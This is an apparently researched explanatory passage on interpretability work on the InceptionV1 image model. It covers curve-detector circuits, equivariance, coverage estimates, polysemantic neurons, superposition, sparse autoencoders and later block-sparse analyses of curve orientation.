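| Input from the early arch detector | 5 × 10 × 1 = 50 | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |
| Input from the early cup detector | 5 × 2 × (−1) = −10 | 3 × 10 × (−1) = −30 |
| Sum | 40 | −24 |
| Output after the ReLU | 40 | 0 |

Without the second grid, the neuron would output 50 for the arch and 6 for the cup, so it would have an echo of its own. The negative weights reduce its response to arches by a fifth and remove its response to cups. They presumably do the same in InceptionV1, where the echoes disappear between mixed3a and mixed3b. They would also explain why neuron 3b:379 has its most negative activations on opposing curves.

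The 25 weights in such a picture don't exist as stored numbers in InceptionV1, which has no direct connections between the early and final curve detectors. The 256 outputs of mixed3a first pass through 32 intermediate channels, and the five-by-five kernels then act on those. To get the weight from early neuron *a* to final neuron *b* at position *p*, the group multiplies the two weights on each path and adds up the 32 products:

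*W*(*a*, *b*, *p*) = Σₖ *u*(*a*, *k*) × *v*(*k*, *b*, *p*)

Here *u* is the weight from neuron *a* to intermediate channel *k*, and *v* is the weight from that channel to neuron *b* at position *p*. The formula leaves out the ReLU on the intermediate channels, so the curve seen in the weights approximates the computation, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rotated copies of one detector

The ten curve detectors have similar patterns of weights, turned to different angles, which the group calls equivariance. In mathematics, a function *f* is equivariant if transforming the input and then applying *f* gives the same result as applying *f* and then transforming the output, so that *f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*) for every transformation *g* in some set. For the curve detectors, *x* is the image around one position, *f*(*x*) is the list of the ten activations, and *g* is a rotation by a multiple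 of 36°.

Suppose the ten activations are 0, 5, 40, 5 and then six zeros. If the image turns by 36 degrees, they become 0, 0, 5, 40, 5 and then five zeros.

The weights have the same symmetry, at least approximately. The grid that connects two curve detectors depends on the angle between their orientations, and if both orientations rotate by the same amount, the grid rotates with them. Two families with ten orientations each have 100 pairs of neurons but only ten possible angles between them, so a researcher who understands ten grids can work out the other 90. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied throughout a program's code, which a reader needs to understand only once.

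Equivariance reduces the amount to explain in the whole curve circuit by a factor of roughly 50, equivalent to going from 50,000 numbers to 1,000. The ten orientations account for a factor of ten, so the rest presumably comes from larger families in the earlier layers and from other repeated patterns.

It also depends on treating the copies as identical, which they aren't. Olah and colleagues warn that one neuron in a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, and that some families lack a neuron where the pattern predicts one. Someone who studied one curve detector and generalised to the other nine would miss such differences. The group illustrated the symmetry between early and final curves with four detectors 90 degrees apart, chosen for their clean weights and even spacing. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the separate neurons as fragments of a single continuous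 representation of orientation, which would make the number ten less important than it looks.

Rotation is only one of the symmetries in InceptionV1. Some families repeat a detector in different colours, and others repeat it at different sizes, usually in different layers. Circle detectors, for example, vary in size. Each has positive weights from curve detectors of every orientation, each on its own side of the circle, so it responds the same way however the image is rotated. Small circle detectors in mixed3a are built this way from the tiny curves of conv2d2, and large ones in mixed4a from the ten curve detectors. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror images more common.

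The group also tested whether it had identified real families or had merely sorted neurons in a convenient way. It trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. If InceptionV1 contains rotated copies of one curve detector, a network with built-in rotation should also learn curve detectors. It learned them, along with counterparts to several other families in mixed3b, such as boundary detectors and oriented fur detectors. The prediction could have failed, though the new network was very inaccurate because the group made no effort to tune it, and the group judged the resemblance between the families by eye.

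Nobody designed InceptionV1 to have rotated copies of the same feature. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for such copies in networks that meet a technical condition on their weights. Researchers have proved that a large class of networks meets this condition, but only conjecture that others do.

### A curve detector built by hand

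The strongest evidence that the group understood the curve circuit is a network it built itself. Olah made the first version, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. The network has about 50,000 weights, like the circuit it imitates. The person who set the weights followed the group's account of the circuit's method, without copying or looking up the weights in InceptionV1. In that account, edges form lines, lines form early curves, and lines and early curves form curves, with positive weights along the tangent at every step.

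In his 2020 talk, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the 50,000 weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program generates all the weights from a short set of rules that is much simpler than the circuit itself, so it counts as an explanation of the circuit. If the group could only have reproduced the detectors by specifying each weight separately, they would have had just a copy.

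Cammarata and colleagues then showed drawn curves to the handmade neurons and to the originals. The handmade neurons approximated the originals' responses across a range of radii and orientations. This is a better test than interpreting existing weights, because a plausible interpretation can leave out something essential without anyone noticing. If the account had left out a step the computation needs, the handmade neurons would probably have failed.

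But the test alone can't show that InceptionV1 uses the same method. Any working curve detector responds to curves at the right angle, so some agreement on drawn curves was likely whatever method the group chose. The evidence for a shared method is that the group found the tangent pattern in the trained weights and also found that this pattern was enough to produce similar responses.

Unlike the natural curve detectors, the handmade network isn't robust to changes in colour and texture. In InceptionV1, the neurons for shapes take in more information about texture and colour with each layer. The line detectors, for example, take in colour contrast. The handmade version reproduces the geometry but leaves out much of this texture and colour information.

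A more informative experiment would replace the ten original neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and measure how many photographs the network still classifies correctly. Nobody appears to have published an accuracy figure for this, so it is hard to say how much the rest of the network depends on the colour and texture processing that the handmade neurons lack.

### The weights that the account leaves out

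The explanation covers the large weights but leaves out many of the smaller ones. One small weight has little effect, but hundreds of them together could have a large effect.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, raised this objection to the group's circuit diagrams in general. A diagram that shows only a few of a neuron's incoming connections omits the rest, and readers can't tell how much of the neuron's behaviour would survive without them. To measure this, Hamblin and colleagues estimated how much each grid of weights in a network affected a chosen neuron, deleted the least important ones, and compared the neuron's activations on 2,000 photographs before and after. They didn't retrain the network, so any behaviour that survived was already present in the original network.

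They tried this on 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including a version of Inception. A small share of the connections was often enough to reproduce a neuron's responses, which supports the idea that researchers can study circuits separately from the rest of the network. But the share needed varied widely. In a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer connections, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original responses when about half the grids remained. With a fifth or fewer remaining, some neurons' responses quickly diverged from the originals, while a few neurons' responses stayed close even with 99.9% of the grids removed.

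For one AlexNet neuron, 13 of the original 12,864 grids were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the original ones. The remaining circuit mainly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the neuron's feature visualization suggested something far more complicated. A diagram with so few connections can therefore be faithful, but confirming this requires a measurement.

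The group's diagrams usually show the neurons with the largest weights. Hamblin and colleagues found that weight size was a worse guide to which connections a neuron depended on than measures that accounted for the connections' effect on that neuron. The comparison isn't exact, because they ranked grids across all the earlier layers at once, while the group's diagrams mostly show one earlier layer at a time.

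Researchers outside the Circuits group also used an automated method to examine a circle detector in AlexNet. Largely separate sets of weights produced its responses to arcs at different angles, and other weights reduced its response to right-angled corners. This resembles the combination of positive and negative weights in the curve circuit, but it doesn't show how much of a curve detector's activity in InceptionV1 comes from the weights that the Circuits group explained.

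### Dog heads that face left and right

Curves are simple, so a critic could accept this account and still doubt that circuits explain how the network detects objects. The group's main answer is a circuit for dog heads, which spans four layers in the middle of the network. Over three of these layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. In the last step, both pathways feed into neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way.

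The pathways inhibit each other at every step. Suppose the evidence for a left-facing head is 6 and the evidence for a right-facing head is 0. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence from its own, the left pathway outputs 6 and the right pathway outputs 0 after the ReLU. If the evidence is 6 on both sides, both pathways output 0. The circuit therefore behaves somewhat like an exclusive or, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Olah and colleagues add that other connections bypass the two pathways, so parts of a head can also influence the later neurons directly.

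The positions of the weights fit this account. Some neurons detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only when it is on the correct side of the neck. In the last step, the positive weights from left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, which lets the snouts line up at the same point.

At least in this circuit, the layout of the parts affects the result. This arrangement surprised the group, because the network could have used a much simpler one that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Researchers who think that such networks rely mainly on texture might expect the simpler arrangement.

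Olah also reported in his talk that when the group removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The failure should be one-sided like this if the account of the circuit is correct, whereas damage to a general detector of fur or snouts should affect animals facing either way.

The published evidence for the edit is limited, however. Olah's slides don't give the number of photographs, the size of the drop in accuracy or the results for animals facing left. The edit also shows only that the right-facing detector matters, not that the two pathways inhibit each other. To test for this inhibition, researchers could delete just the negative weights between the pathways and check whether images with conflicting cues then excite both. In *Zoom In*, the group said it planned to return to the circuit in a later article and test its theory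 by editing the weights, but none of the thread's nine articles did so.

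## How much of the model was understood

Coverage is the share of a model that people have explained. For InceptionV1 it ranges from under 1% to about 80%, depending on what one counts and which layers one includes.

| What one counts | Explained | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole network | about 3,000 | about 10,000 | 30% |
| Neurons in early vision | about 845 | 1,056 | 80% |
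| Neurons in later layers | about 2,155 | about 8,944 | 24% |
| Weights, for the curve circuit alone | about 50,000 | about 6.8 million | 0.7% |
| Classification accuracy | no published figure | – | – |

### Neurons

In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that the group understood about 3,000 of the model's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. These figures imply that the group understood about 24% of the neurons in the later layers. Eighty percent of the 1,056 neurons in early vision is about 845, which leaves about 2,155 understood neurons among the other 8,944.

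The 24% is rough, mainly because the total number of neurons is uncertain. It assumes a total of 10,000, but the outputs of the network's twelve layers add up to 5,808. If Olah's 3,000 understood neurons all came from those outputs, the later layers would have 4,752 neurons and their coverage would be 45%. Rounding in the 3,000 matters somewhat less. With a total of 10,000, a true count between 2,500 and 3,500 would put coverage of the later layers between 19% and 30%.

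Olah's slides also don't give a test that a neuron had to pass to count as understood "quite well", and the people who explained the neurons also decided which explanations were good enough. A better estimate would come from outsiders checking the group's explanations for a random sample of neurons. Nobody seems to have done this, but *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well outsiders could predict the behaviour of randomly chosen neurons. It used 84 neurons from each of nine networks, including InceptionV1, and 30 people judged each neuron. Their task, the same as in the 2020 experiments on feature visualization, was to choose between two new photographs.

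With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time and guessed right in half of the remaining 40% of cases. That 60% is twice Olah's 30%, but the task is much less demanding than giving an explanation, and scores fell sharply when the researchers used less extreme photographs. The researchers also gave every layer equal weight when sampling neurons, so a neuron in a small layer was more likely to be included than one in a large layer.

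### The map of early vision

The group's work on early vision is easier to inspect because in 2020 it published a map that sorts the neurons in the first five layers into categories. The map came from Olah's effort to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. To categorize a neuron, the researchers looked at its feature visualization, the photographs that activated it, and its connections to the layers before and after.

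The Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors of the first layer are messier than their counterparts in other networks, probably because the training methods of 2014 adjusted the earliest layers poorly. The groups become more varied in mixed3a, and include black-and-white detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The large weights of the black-and-white detectors are almost all negative and come from colour detectors, so they fire when colour is absent. High-low frequency detectors fire when one side has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred, which often happens where an object stands in front of an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues had not expected such a feature and found it simple once they understood it. In mixed3b, boundary detectors combine this cue with others, such as changes of colour, to find where one object ends and another begins.

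The researchers suspected that some of their groups of neurons reflect real divisions in the network, but they described many others as categories of convenience or said they had low confidence in them. They spent months on the ten curve detectors and only a few minutes on many other neurons. Some neurons in mixed3b didn't fit any neat category. They seemed partway to detecting a particular animal body part but still responded to many other things.

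Even a correct label can mislead readers about what a neuron is for. The triangle detectors in mixed3a respond to triangles, but later layers often seem to use them as general detectors of several edges at once. A neuron's place on the map is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the seven arguments for the curve detectors. The 80% figure for early vision probably includes many neurons that the group had examined only briefly.

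The neuron taxonomy that Olah's group published ends at mixed3b. In April 2021, thirteen months after the thread began, Voss and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *Branch Specialization* that the group still had no full taxonomy of the next layer, mixed4a. However many of the later neurons the group understood, it never published a comparable account of them that others could check.

### Weights

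The curve circuit is the only circuit in InceptionV1 that the group is known to have rebuilt from scratch. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the rebuilt circuit was a good validation of the group's methods. That is fair, but the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights are only about 0.7% of the model's 6.8 million.

The 0.7% is low partly because the standard is strict. The group also explained some of the weights behind dog heads, circles, high-low frequency detectors and several other features, but nobody appears to have counted those weights. Even in the curve circuit, the group didn't understand every small weight, so 50,000 is slightly too high as a count of explained weights.

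Early vision, the first five layers, also contains only about a tenth of the model's weights, or about 650,000 by the layer-by-layer counts of Szegedy and colleagues. Later layers have more weights because they contain more neurons, and each neuron takes input from more neurons in the layer before.

When researchers understand only some of the neurons, they can also interpret a much smaller share of the weights, because interpreting a connection requires understanding the neurons at both ends. Suppose a group understands 80% of the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers, and these neurons connect to each other no more often than chance. It then understands both neurons in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs. At 24% per layer, the figure is about 6%. On this simple estimate, the group could have interpreted most of the connections within early vision but very few in later layers, where the network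 combines evidence for particular categories.

### Accuracy

Nobody appears to have measured how much of InceptionV1's accuracy the explanations account for, even for the curve detectors. That measurement would matter most to someone who wants to know why the model classifies photographs correctly.

A measurement would need a suitable baseline. Suppose that the network classifies 69% of photographs correctly, that deleting the curve detectors lowers this to 65%, and that handmade replacements raise it to 68%. The replacements recover three of the four percentage points lost, or 75%. Without the deletion step, a researcher might report that the network kept 68/69, or 99%, of its accuracy, even though most of that accuracy would come from parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

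*Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open problems for researchers, includes the questions of how much performance hand-coded curve detectors could recover and whether they could handle colour. It also proposes testing the group's account of the curve circuit by causal scrubbing, which replaces activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. According to the list, adapting this method to images would take significant conceptual work because researchers can't control an image's content precisely enough.

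*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measured how small a part of a network can reproduce some of its behaviour. The study removed connections from circuits for individual output categories and scored how well each circuit still did the job of the original output neuron. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. Scores peaked at nearly twice those of the full network when a median of about 13% of the connections remained, perhaps because competing pathways in the full network interfere with each other.

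These results offer hope of explaining a category without explaining the whole network. But finding the connections that matter is only a first step toward explaining them, and 5% of InceptionV1's weights would be 340,000, almost seven times as many as in the curve circuit.

Olah and colleagues accepted from the start that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole model's behaviour. They expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about the model down into statements about circuits. The Circuits thread didn't do this for any of the model's 1,000 categories.

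### Patterns larger than a circuit

Explaining thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so it would help if the network had larger parts that researchers could study as units. The thread's last two articles describe patterns of this kind.

In the first pattern, branch specialization, neurons with related functions often end up in the same parallel branch of an Inception module, although nobody designed the network that way. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch contains only 32 of the 256 neurons but all nine detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch contains 96 of the 480 neurons and all 30 that the group classed as curve-related. If each of those 30 independently had a one-in-five chance of being in that branch, the probability of finding them all there would be 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹.

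Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, and kernel size alone isn't enough either, though larger kernels could be better suited to curves. *Branch Specialization* points out that mixed3a and mixed3b have fairly similar features, yet the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors and that of mixed3b has no colour detectors. The group guesses that specialization reinforces itself during training. Once the first step of a branch has some features useful for detecting curves, the second step tends to learn curves, which makes it more useful for the first step to supply those features.

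There is less evidence beyond early vision. For the 5×5 branch of mixed4a, the group could say only that it seemed to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, gives examples from mixed4a to mixed4e and reports that similar features tend to appear in branches with the same kernel size across layers, but still calls branch specialization in the later layers "still an enigma".

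The second pattern, weight banding, appears in the last convolutional layer, mixed5b. When the weights into its neurons are plotted by position, they form horizontal stripes throughout the layer. The stripes looked so uniform that the group first took them for a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) traces them to the network's next step, global average pooling, which averages each neuron's output over all 49 positions and so discards where in the photograph something appeared. Horizontal stripes make a neuron sensitive to relative height but not to left or right. The group hypothesizes that the network learns them to preserve some information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise remove.

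The group tested this by training new networks. When it rotated all the training photographs by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so they come from the content of the photographs. The stripes disappeared when the group removed the averaging step from a simplified network. Both results held when it trained InceptionV1 and another common network, ResNet50, from scratch. A third network, VGG19, responded to the rotation but kept its stripes without the averaging step, so the hypothesis doesn't explain every case.

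Both patterns describe hundreds of neurons at once, but add little to coverage. A researcher who knows that all the curve-related neurons share a branch knows where to look for them, but still has to work out what each one does. *Weight Banding* calls the small scale of circuits research one of the field's major limitations, and presents larger patterns as a possible way to reach a higher-level account of the network.

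### The challenge to understand one network completely

When Olah set the challenge to "fully understand" a single network in 2020, he also asked how anyone would formalize the goal. This is difficult because each way of counting coverage would make a poor definition of success. Nobody could find a clear meaning for every neuron, since *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that some don't have one, partly because some are polysemantic. Rebuilding the network with the same accuracy would avoid that problem, but the rebuilt network might reach the same answers by a different method. A stricter standard might extend the group's work on curves by requiring researchers to generate the whole network from rules much shorter than its list of weights, and then show that the result matches the original in its intermediate steps as well as its answers.

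Nobody seems to have claimed to have met the challenge under any definition. In 2024, Gorton still described the Circuits thread as "trying to reverse engineer" InceptionV1, and applied newer methods only to the early vision layers. In 2025, Bozoukov used similar methods on later layers, but was looking for examples of specialization rather than trying to account for every feature.

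## Neurons with several meanings, and later revisions of the curve findings

The main obstacle to explaining the rest of InceptionV1 was its polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called them a major challenge that significantly limited what researchers could work out about a network. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Feature visualization produces separate pictures of a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common pattern. This suggests that the neuron is not responding to a subtle shared feature, such as the resemblance between eyes and headlights.

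A neuron can respond to very different pictures without being polysemantic. Some of the model's dog-head neurons fire for heads facing either left or right, but "dog head" describes both cases. Neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic because it can only be described accurately by listing the different things it responds to.

A list of meanings is still a usable description of one neuron, but it makes the weights hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron with five meanings connects to a neuron in the next layer that also has five. When the first neuron fires, the weight between them raises the second by the same amount, whichever of the five things is in the photograph. That single weight therefore stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between meanings. Perhaps only one is useful, such as a link from cars to vans, and the other 24 are side effects that other weights have to cancel. A researcher can't tell which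 one is useful from the weight alone. With a third neuron of the same kind, there are 125 chains of meanings to consider.

Olah and colleagues saw two possible solutions to the problem of polysemantic neurons. Researchers might "unfold" a trained network into a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, or they might train networks that never form polysemantic neurons. The later work on InceptionV1 takes the first approach.

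### A car detector spread over dog neurons

InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs in one layer and then mixes them in the next. Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that combines wheels and windows to detect cars and seems to detect nothing else. The next layer could have passed this signal on through another car neuron, but the weights spread it over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This is evidence against the idea that polysemantic neurons are an accident of training that occurs because the network has trouble separating cars from dogs.

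Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also carry other features. Olah and colleagues believed this saves neurons for more important tasks, which is plausible for a network that has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. But in 2020 their evidence was a few circuits like this one, and they had no theory of when superposition should occur.

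For example, two neurons, A and B, might have to represent three features: dog, cat and car. A dog adds 10 to A, a cat adds 10 to B, and a car adds 10 to both. Both neurons are polysemantic, since A fires for dogs and cars and B fires for cats and cars. The next layer recovers the three features using the sums in the last three columns, which show the values after the ReLU.

| In view | A | B | Dog: A − B | Cat: B − A | Car: A + B − 10 |
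|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dog and cat | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dog and car | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The network detects every feature correctly when it appears alone, but two features that appear together interfere. A dog beside a cat registers as a car, and a dog beside a car makes the car seem twice as strong.

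How much this matters depends on how often features appear together. If each of the three features is present at 1% of positions, independently of the others, at least one is present at about 3% of positions but two or more at only 0.03%. The reading is then wrong at about 1% of the positions where at least one feature is present. If each feature is present at half of all positions, that share rises to 57%. Most visual features are rare. As noted in lecture slides from Stanford (2026), most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, no curve and no dog head.

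The two-neuron example also fails for a dog with a strength of 15, which would register as a dog and a faint car. A layer with hundreds of neurons can keep such interference much smaller. If a car with a strength of 10 adds 1 to each of 100 neurons, the next layer can recover the full 10 by multiplying each value by 0.1 and adding up the results. If a dog then adds 10 to one of those neurons, the car reading rises by only 1. Geometrically, each feature is a direction, meaning the fixed proportions in which it activates the neurons. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

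*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah's group at Anthropic and Martin Wattenberg, made the idea precise. It studied very small networks whose features the researchers had chosen, so they could see when the networks represented more features than they had neurons. The deciding factor was how rare the features were. According to Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, the larger goal was to list every feature in a model, which might give confidence that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. For InceptionV1, the theory implied that the neurons were an incomplete list of features, even in layers where most neurons seemed easy to describe.

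### Gorton's sparse autoencoders

In 2024, almost ten years after the model's release, Gorton looked for the missing features in the five layers of early vision. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of the neurons' activations at one position of the image, and *b* is a fixed baseline. Each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is present. *f*ᵢ(*x*) is zero for most features at most positions.

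Training adjusts the directions to make the sum match *x* closely while keeping the total of the feature activations low. When the same activity can be written in different ways, the second requirement determines which is used. In the example above, an activity of 10 in both A and B could be a dog plus a cat or a single car. If the penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its direction, the penalty for the dog and cat together is 10 + 10 = 20. The car's direction has a length of √2, so the penalty for the car alone is about 14, and the autoencoder would represent the activity as a car. This is a guess that assumes few features are present at once, and it is the better guess if dogs and cats rarely appear together.

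Gorton's autoencoders learned twice as many features as there were neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two layers, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. They trained on five billion sets of activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Gorton's sampling favored positions with strong activations, because most positions show background and produce little activity. To save computing time, Gorton covered only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. The 5×5 branch has 96 neurons, so its autoencoder learned 768 features.

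An autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers have to interpret them much as they interpret neurons. Gorton used feature visualizations and photographs sampled from ten levels of activation, plus drawn curves for the curve detectors.

Some of the features had been hidden in neurons that the Circuits group could not categorize, such as neuron 44 of conv2d1. The autoencoder split it into detectors for gradual changes of brightness at various angles, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns. In mixed3b, neuron 376 responds to object boundaries, but more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder seems to have divided it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector with the same orientation. The second case is more troubling for the 2020 map because a researcher could have given neuron 376 a sensible label without suspecting that it combined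 two features.

The curve detectors were the best test because much was already known about them, including the gaps between their orientations. Gorton found features that closely matched the known neurons and others that responded to curves in several of the gaps. No single neuron corresponds to these additional curve detectors, so nobody could have found them by inspecting one neuron at a time.

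The group had also found "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, and had suggested that these help to fill the gaps. Gorton examined one, neuron 359. It split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, but also into a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties on total activation. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two ordinary ones strengthened. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but the penalty is designed to favor descriptions that use less total activation. The trend shows that describing the activity with two separate curve features takes less total activation, but it does not show whether later layers treat the two separately.

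Gorton called the paper a very early report that offered examples without trying to show systematically that they were typical. It includes no count of how many of the learned features made sense and no analysis of the weights behind the new curve detectors. The evidence for these detectors is therefore narrower than the evidence for the original ten, which rested on seven arguments.

In a later version, Gorton also corrected the paper's assumption that each feature would probably stay in the branch whose kernel size suited it best, which had made training on a single branch seem reasonable. A new autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, which agrees with the Circuits group's findings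 on branch specialization. The features from the first version remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss other features.

### From separate detectors to one continuous representation

Curve detectors seem to exist for ten orientations and also for orientations in between, and by late 2024 there were signs that they had no definite number. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on mixed3b's responses to 32 versions of each image, made up of 16 rotations and their mirror images. The autoencoder had to predict all 32 responses from the response to the original image alone. Each feature therefore came with a record of how its pattern of activity changes when the image rotates, and two features that are rotated copies of each other have the same record in a shifted order.

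Grouping features by this similarity produced clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits group had sorted by hand. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while one line feature matched itself after half a turn, as expected. Some clusters had no clear internal divisions. For example, the cluster for corners and small indentations ranged continuously from angular to curved. Gorton also mentioned evidence that the curve features form a manifold, here a continuous curved path through the space of possible activations.

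The kind of autoencoder Gorton first used can't represent such a path as a single feature, because each of its features is a single direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) noted that researchers had been conflating the idea that features add up with the idea that each feature has only one dimension. According to the note, the first idea is much more important. If some features had several dimensions, most existing methods would need little change, but if features did not add up, even the meaning of a weight would be in doubt.

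*Structuring Sparsity*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, still describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few parts, but each part is now a combination of all the directions in a block instead of a single direction. The overall size of a block's activity shows how strongly something is present, and the mix of directions shows which variant it is. Nick Cammarata, who labelled the curve photographs for the 2020 study, co-wrote the paper.

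Suppose a layer represents a curve's orientation θ as a point on a circle, with cos θ along one direction and sin θ along another. A block of these two directions can represent every orientation exactly. An autoencoder that can use only one direction at a time has to place separate directions around the circle. With ten of them, 36° apart, a curve halfway between two is 18° from the nearest, and the error is sin 18°, or 31% of the signal. With forty, the largest error is 8%. The number of "curve detectors" then depends on how many directions the autoencoder has available and how much error is acceptable. *Structuring Sparsity* argues that this is why sparse autoencoders find so many.

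The researchers tested the method on artificial data made from 128 known shapes, half of them straight segments and half curved forms such as circles and spheres, with four added together at a time. Single blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, even when it could combine as many directions as the shape required. This test shows how well the method works when the data is a sum of such shapes. *Structuring Sparsity* treats the idea that a trained network is built that way as a hypothesis.

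On InceptionV1, a single block was active for drawn curves at every orientation from 0° to 360°. The researchers had given it 16 directions, far more than a circle needs. As the drawn curve makes a full turn, the block's activity follows a closed path. Any such path is a sum of harmonics, components that repeat once per turn, twice per turn and so on. The first three harmonics account for 89% of the variance in the block's activity as the curve turns.

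| Harmonic | Repeats every | Share of variance in the block | Share in the network's raw response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 360° | 59% | 44% |
| Second | 180° | 18% | 26% |
| Third | 120° | 12% | 17% |

The first harmonic alone could identify every orientation. The second has the same value after a curve is turned by 180 degrees, and the third has the same value after a turn of 120 degrees. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that nobody had documented these higher harmonics before. They also use the second harmonic to explain why some families of curve neurons in InceptionV1 repeat every 180 degrees. The symmetry matches, but they don't trace the weights to show that those neurons depend on the second harmonic.

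Harmonics can be misleading because any response can be written as a sum of them. The researchers therefore fed the same block an artificial signal containing only the first harmonic and random noise of matching strength. The second and third harmonics each accounted for 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real data, so noise can't explain the real ones. The block didn't create them either, since they are even stronger in the network's raw response.

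This test does not distinguish one continuous representation from ten separate detectors, because a group of neurons with bell-shaped responses to orientation also produces harmonics of decreasing strength. If each bell has a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the first three harmonics hold about 54%, 30% and 12% of the variance, which is not far from their shares in the raw response. The harmonics are real, but they are roughly what the bell-shaped responses that the Circuits group had already measured in 2020 would produce.

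The higher harmonics may still have a function. Anthropic's note had suggested that a network might bend a continuous feature into a more complicated shape than a circle to keep similar values distinguishable, and that what looks like noise might be essential to that shape. The published figures fit this idea. For two curves 36° apart, the points are about one and a half times as far apart on a path with the block's first three harmonics as on a circle with the same total variance. That would help later layers tell neighbouring orientations apart.

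### Whether the 2020 account was wrong

The most critical reading is that the Circuits group chose the wrong unit of study. It examined the network neuron by neuron and counted ten curve detectors in mixed3b. In the same network, Gorton's method found more than ten, and the 2026 method found one block. If the number of things to explain depends this much on the method, then "80% of the neurons in early vision" is a poor measure of the share of features that people understand. Some of the neurons in that figure may, like neuron 376, combine several features under one plausible label.

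But neurons are part of how InceptionV1 computes, because the ReLU acts on each one separately, so they are not an arbitrary unit. Autoencoder features and the newer method's blocks, by contrast, belong to tools that researchers trained afterwards. Olah and colleagues also defined features as directions from the beginning, with single neurons as a common special case, and described superposition in the same article. The criticism therefore applies more to the group's way of working and its counts than to its stated theory.

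Gorton's results are better evidence that the account was incomplete than that it was wrong. The original curve detectors reappeared almost unchanged, and the new ones filled gaps that the group had already seen in its plots. But the missing features belonged to the same family as the curve detectors, which were the most carefully studied neurons in the model, so the group probably missed more in families it studied for only a few minutes.

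The 2026 result fits a third interpretation, that the account was correct at a coarser level. If the layer represents orientation as a continuous path, each of the ten neurons gives one measurement of the position on that path, and its bell-shaped response follows from the path's shape. The main predictions stay the same. Turning a photograph still makes one neuron stop firing as the next starts, and the handmade detectors that Cammarata and colleagues built from their account still approximate the originals. Goodfire says that no single autoencoder feature captures a whole curved manifold, but that a group of features together can reconstruct it. The same should be true of a group of neurons, except where there are gaps between them.

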